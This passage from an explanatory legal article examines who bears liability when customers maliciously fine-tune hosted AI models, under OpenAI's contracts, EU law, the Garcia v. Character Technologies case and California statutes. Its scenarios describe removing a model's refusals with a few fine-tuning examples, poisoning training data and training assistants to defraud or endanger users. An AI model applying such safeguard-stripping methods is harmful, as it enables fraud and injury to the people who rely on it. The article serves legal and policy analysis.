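Liability is a legal duty to answer for a loss. A claimant usually needs a legally recognised injury and a rule that connects the defendant to it. Hosting is evidence of a connection, but it does not create an injury, and few rules make a provider liable for hosting alone. A contract can also require the customer to pay the provider's losses, so the party that a court holds liable may not be the one that finally bears the loss.

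### What the customer agrees to

OpenAI's standard contract for businesses, the Services Agreement, puts nearly all the responsibility on the customer. The May 2025 text lets the customer build OpenAI's models into products and offer those products to others. The customer owns the outputs and is "solely responsible" for how anyone uses them. The customer is also responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its product's users do. The customer may not break the law or OpenAI's policies, violate other people's rights or bypass safety measures.

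OpenAI promises not to use customers' content to improve its services unless they agree. That closes off one route by which a hostile customer could poison the training data of the next base model.

If a customer breaks the agreement, OpenAI can limit or suspend its access, without warning if necessary. It can end the contract if the customer has not fixed a serious breach within 30 days of written notice. OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, but it may keep abusive content and share information about it to protect others. As a result, a victim who discovers a year later that a chatbot was used to cheat them may find that the training file is gone, unless OpenAI had already recognised the abuse.

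The agreement also requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its costs when an outsider brings a claim related to the customer's content, the customer's applications or use that breaks the agreement. The clause on applications applies even without misconduct. Suppose a retailer's chatbot injures a shopper because an agency planted bad examples in the training data. If the shopper sued OpenAI, the retailer would have to pay OpenAI's legal bills and any damages, although the retailer was a victim too. A customer whose API key was stolen and used could face a similar demand, since customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts.

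OpenAI indemnifies customers against some claims that its services infringe intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* extend this to outputs, but not if the customer ignored safety features, should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or had no right to use its fine-tuning files. A customer who trained a writing tool in good faith on out-of-copyright novels might therefore be covered if the model recited a living author's book, but one who trained the same model to extract that book would not. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, excluded claims that arose from fine-tuning "by any party other than us". The parties could dispute whether this covered fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, since the customer orders the training but OpenAI carries it out.

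ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the latest Services Agreement to 1 January 2026, so some of the May 2025 wording may be out of date. But many of the same clauses appear in OpenAI's contract for US federal agencies, which the government approved on 30 April 2026.

| Term | Standard agreement, May 2025 | Federal agreement, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for use of outputs | Customer | Customer |
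| Customer's indemnity to OpenAI | Covers breaches, customer content and customer applications | Deleted |
| Suspension of the whole service | For breaking the agreement or policies, if the law requires it, or in a security emergency | Only if the law requires it or in a security emergency |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration | The procedure for federal contract disputes |
| Limit on each side's liability | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions | The same, but no limit for fraud, or for injury or death through the seller's negligence |

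US agencies generally cannot sign an open-ended promise to pay, so OpenAI dropped the indemnity for them, though it still hosts the model and sends out the answers in the same way. Who pays for a lawsuit therefore depends partly on bargaining power, and a small firm that clicks "I agree" has very little.

These terms also make it harder to frame the provider. A customer who trained a model to misbehave and then complained would have to go to arbitration, under a clause making the customer responsible for the outputs. A customer who had paid OpenAI $300 over the past year could normally recover at most $300. OpenAI's claim against a customer who deliberately bypassed its safeguards would have no such limit and could include lost profits. An accomplice who had not agreed to the terms could still go to court, but OpenAI could then demand that the customer cover the cost.

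These contract terms do not bind the people who get hurt. The teacher never agreed to arbitration or a liability cap, and neither did most users of a customer's product. OpenAI warns users in its terms for custom GPTs that the name does not mean OpenAI endorses them, but someone who uses a fine-tuned model inside another company's app may never see a notice like that. The contract determines how the provider and the customer split any damages, but whether they owe any depends on the law where the injured person sues.

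### When a customer becomes the provider in the EU

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. If fine-tuning makes the customer the provider of a new model, some of those duties move to the customer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when that happens.

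A customer becomes a provider if it makes a significant change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale danger that the most capable models could pose. The Commission presumes such a change when

computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model

Few customers know the second number, because companies often keep it secret. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a customer who cannot know or estimate it instead uses a figure of one third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ for any other model.

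The threshold is far above what a hostile customer needs. Computing power grows roughly in line with the amount of text a model processes in training. For the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens, a third would be about 87 billion tokens. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, ten examples and five passes were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If each example had 500 tokens, the model processed:

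10 × 500 × 5 = 25,000 tokens

That is about 3.5 million times less than the threshold for the smaller model. A customer could turn a safe model into a fraudster's assistant hundreds of times without becoming a provider.

A customer who removes a very capable model's refusals could arguably become its provider under EU rules, even if the fine-tuning uses less than a third of the computing that trained the original model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that regulators will assess significant change case by case, and Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls the one-third figure an indicative criterion. A regulator might say that removing the refusals changes the model's systemic risk however little computing it takes. But the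 European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed a third, and a customer could fairly rely on that.

Slaughter and May note that if a customer did cross the threshold, both the customer and the original provider might have to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the modifier's documentation, training-data summary and copyright policy need to cover only the modification, but that anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model to this extent takes on all the duties for such models. A customer below the threshold can still have other duties. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a company that builds a model into a product for the EU market is responsible for the product's compliance, while the model's maker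 remains responsible for the model.

So the Act leaves the provider answerable to regulators for the base model after most fine-tuning jobs. This partly supports Huang and colleagues, but they describe a different kind of liability. The Act does not entitle a fraud victim to compensation from the provider. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue for compensation over harm involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

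### Defective software after 9 December 2026

Injured people in the EU will have a better route to compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly covers software, including software that people use over the internet, whereas it was doubtful whether the old rules did. A claimant has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

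The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that was not for professional use. It does not cover purely financial loss, so if the teacher lived in Dublin and had lost €4,000, she could not use it to recover the money. The 800 borrowers whom the broker's assistant steered into more expensive loans could not use it either.

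When the damage qualifies, the claimant can sue the manufacturer of the finished product and may also be able to sue the maker of a defective component, such as the model inside a chatbot. The component maker is liable if the manufacturer authorised the component's inclusion and the component made the product defective. It has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions to it. A provider would argue that a customer's training file is such an instruction.

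The claimant could reply that the provider did the training, kept the weights and supplied the defective model. The directive treats someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but only if the original manufacturer did not control the change. A manufacturer controls a change if it makes the change or consents to it. Hosting could therefore count against the provider here, though for a different reason from the one Huang and colleagues give. It matters much more that the provider altered the model than how the answer was delivered.

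No court has decided how these rules apply to hosted fine-tuning. It is also unclear whether a copy that a customer orders in 2027 is a new product or part of a base model released in 2025. The period at issue is short for OpenAI, which will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs four weeks after the directive begins to apply, and much longer for companies that keep selling the service.

### The claims against Google

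The closest American case included a claim against a company upstream of the product, though it did not involve fine-tuning. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google, where they used to work.

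In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. At that stage, the judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true and decide only whether they would support a claim. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

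Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if its part was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in building the part into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised processors. The judge found these allegations sufficient, though it would not have been enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to a model that Google had described publicly. Google told Law360 that it had not designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

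A fine-tuning provider looks more exposed than Google on this point, because nobody could dispute that it supplied the model. It also does the training, which a claimant would call a substantial role. The provider could answer that it processes thousands of files automatically and takes no part in designing its customers' products.

Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That requires proof that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known, and that it helped substantially. Selling ordinary services that are available to everyone would not be enough. The judge contrasted Google with Twitter, which the Supreme Court had found not liable in 2023 for terrorists' use of a platform open to the general public. Garcia alleged that Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and that they suited Character Technologies'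 particular needs.

Here a fine-tuning provider looks much safer. A self-serve product with one price list for everybody resembles Twitter's, even though each customer gets a different model. The provider would also rarely know what a fraudster planned. A failed safety check might be only a warning sign, which would not amount to actual knowledge. But a provider that kept the model running after a detailed complaint from a victim would be in a much weaker position.

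The judge also allowed a negligence claim, reasoning that the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and that they could control it. A hosted provider cannot plausibly claim that it didn't know of the general risk, which researchers have publicised since 2023, or that it couldn't switch a model off. But a provider may foresee that some customer will misuse the service without foreseeing a particular fraud, and courts differ on how far a duty of care extends.

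A claimant would also have to overcome the argument that the harm came from words. The judge treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and characters that insisted they were human, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was protected speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the heartbreaking facts and her uncertainty about the technology influenced the ruling.

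In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, but did not make the terms public. The court will therefore not decide whether Google was liable. The 2025 order decided only that Garcia could try to prove her claims, and other courts can cite its reasoning but do not have to follow it.

### Two bills in California

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that Huang and colleagues cite in their framing scenario, would have been poorly suited to that scenario. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general would have enforced it, and a customer with a transcript of abusive answers would have had no claim under it. In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report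 serious incidents.

AB 316, another Californian law, is more relevant to ordinary injuries. Since 1 January 2026, it has prevented a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. After a malicious fine-tuning job, this applies to both the provider, which developed the model, and the customer, which modified it. For example, a broker sued in California because its assistant recommended a more expensive loan could not argue that the assistant did so autonomously.

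AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not create a new right to sue. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or blame someone else. In a case of malicious fine-tuning, the provider would want to blame its customer.

### A customer who keeps the text to itself

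Suppose a customer trains a model to produce violent abuse, reads the outputs and shows them to nobody. The customer could hardly sue the provider, because the customer got what it ordered and accepted responsibility for the outputs. The provider could sue for breach of contract, but it would recover little unless the breach had cost it money, so it would do better to close the account. Nobody else has a claim, because nobody else was affected.

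If a malicious customer's method would work on any copy of a very capable model, the European Commission, as regulator, might ask whether the provider had dealt properly with the model's systemic risk. It has not done so in a fine-tuning case. Any fine would be for poor precautions, so the Commission could impose one even if nobody had been hurt.

The arguments change when an individual customer is harmed by acting on the model's answers. Someone in distress might train a model to encourage self-harm and then follow its advice. The provider would argue that this person had made the model dangerous. The family could reply, as Garcia did, that the company had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. The EU directive allows a court to reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, but no court has applied that rule to someone harmed by a model they retrained.

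### A customer who defrauds strangers

The teacher has a clear claim against the fraudster for deceit. The fraudster can't blame the model, because he wrote the training file and chose whom to contact. The bank he impersonated could also sue him for misusing its name. In practice, the teacher and the bank may not find him or any assets worth recovering.

Her claim against the provider is much weaker. English courts rarely make one party pay for another's deliberate wrongdoing, especially when the loss is only financial. In the EU, the directive excludes financial loss. An American victim who alleged aiding and abetting would have to show that the provider knew about the fraud and gave it substantial help. Her chances would improve if she could show that the provider had ignored earlier reports about the same model, but she is unlikely to know which company's model generated the message.

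Banks or other payment firms will probably repay the teacher, although they did not train the model, host it or write to her. Since October 2024, UK rules have required these firms to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, so if she got the full £4,000 back, each would lose £2,000. Parliament and the regulator put the cost on them partly because they are well placed to stop suspicious payments, a reason that has little to do with who did wrong.

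If a court did hold the provider liable, the provider could seek repayment under the fraudster's indemnity, but it could recover only what the fraudster had left. An indemnity therefore protects the provider better against honest, solvent customers than against the customers most likely to cause a lawsuit.

### A customer whose product injures its users

A user who is physically injured has the best chance of holding the provider liable. Suppose a vitamin shop in Germany fine-tunes a hosted model in 2027 to tell people with worrying symptoms that they don't need a doctor. A woman follows the advice, delays treatment and loses the sight in one eye.

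She could sue the shop as the assistant's manufacturer under the new directive, and also for negligence or fraud. She could also sue the provider as the maker of a defective component. The provider would argue that the shop's training file caused the defect, and she would reply that the provider trained and ran the model. If the court found both liable, she could collect her full damages from either. The provider could not use its contract with the shop to limit what it owed her.

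The provider might also argue that bad advice is information, not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a claim by a reader who had followed a newspaper remedy that said to leave horseradish on the skin for far too long. The court held that inaccurate health advice did not make a printed newspaper defective. A chatbot is different because its design produces the advice, and it can ask the woman about her symptoms before it answers. Under the Florida judge's approach, it would help her to stress design choices, such as the lack of any warning to see a doctor. Whether a European court would accept this distinction is perhaps the most important untested question for providers.

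If she won €300,000 from the provider, the provider spent €80,000 on lawyers and it could recover only €40,000 from the shop, the bill would be:

provider's final cost = damages + legal costs − amount recovered from the customer

= €300,000 + €80,000 − €40,000 = €340,000

The woman would still be the person who was hurt. If the shop were a large chain, it could pay the whole €380,000 under its indemnity, and the provider might lose nothing despite being held liable in court.

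The loan broker's 800 customers each lost £600 but were not injured, so they would have to rely on rules about misleading sales and financial advice. Under those rules, responsibility would fall on the broker, which knew about the commission and ordered the steering. The provider saw only polite conversations about monthly payments. Suing over £600 is rarely worth the cost for one borrower, so a regulator or a group claim would probably have to recover the money. Until then, the broker would keep the extra commission, the more expensive lender would keep the interest, and the provider would go on charging for every conversation.
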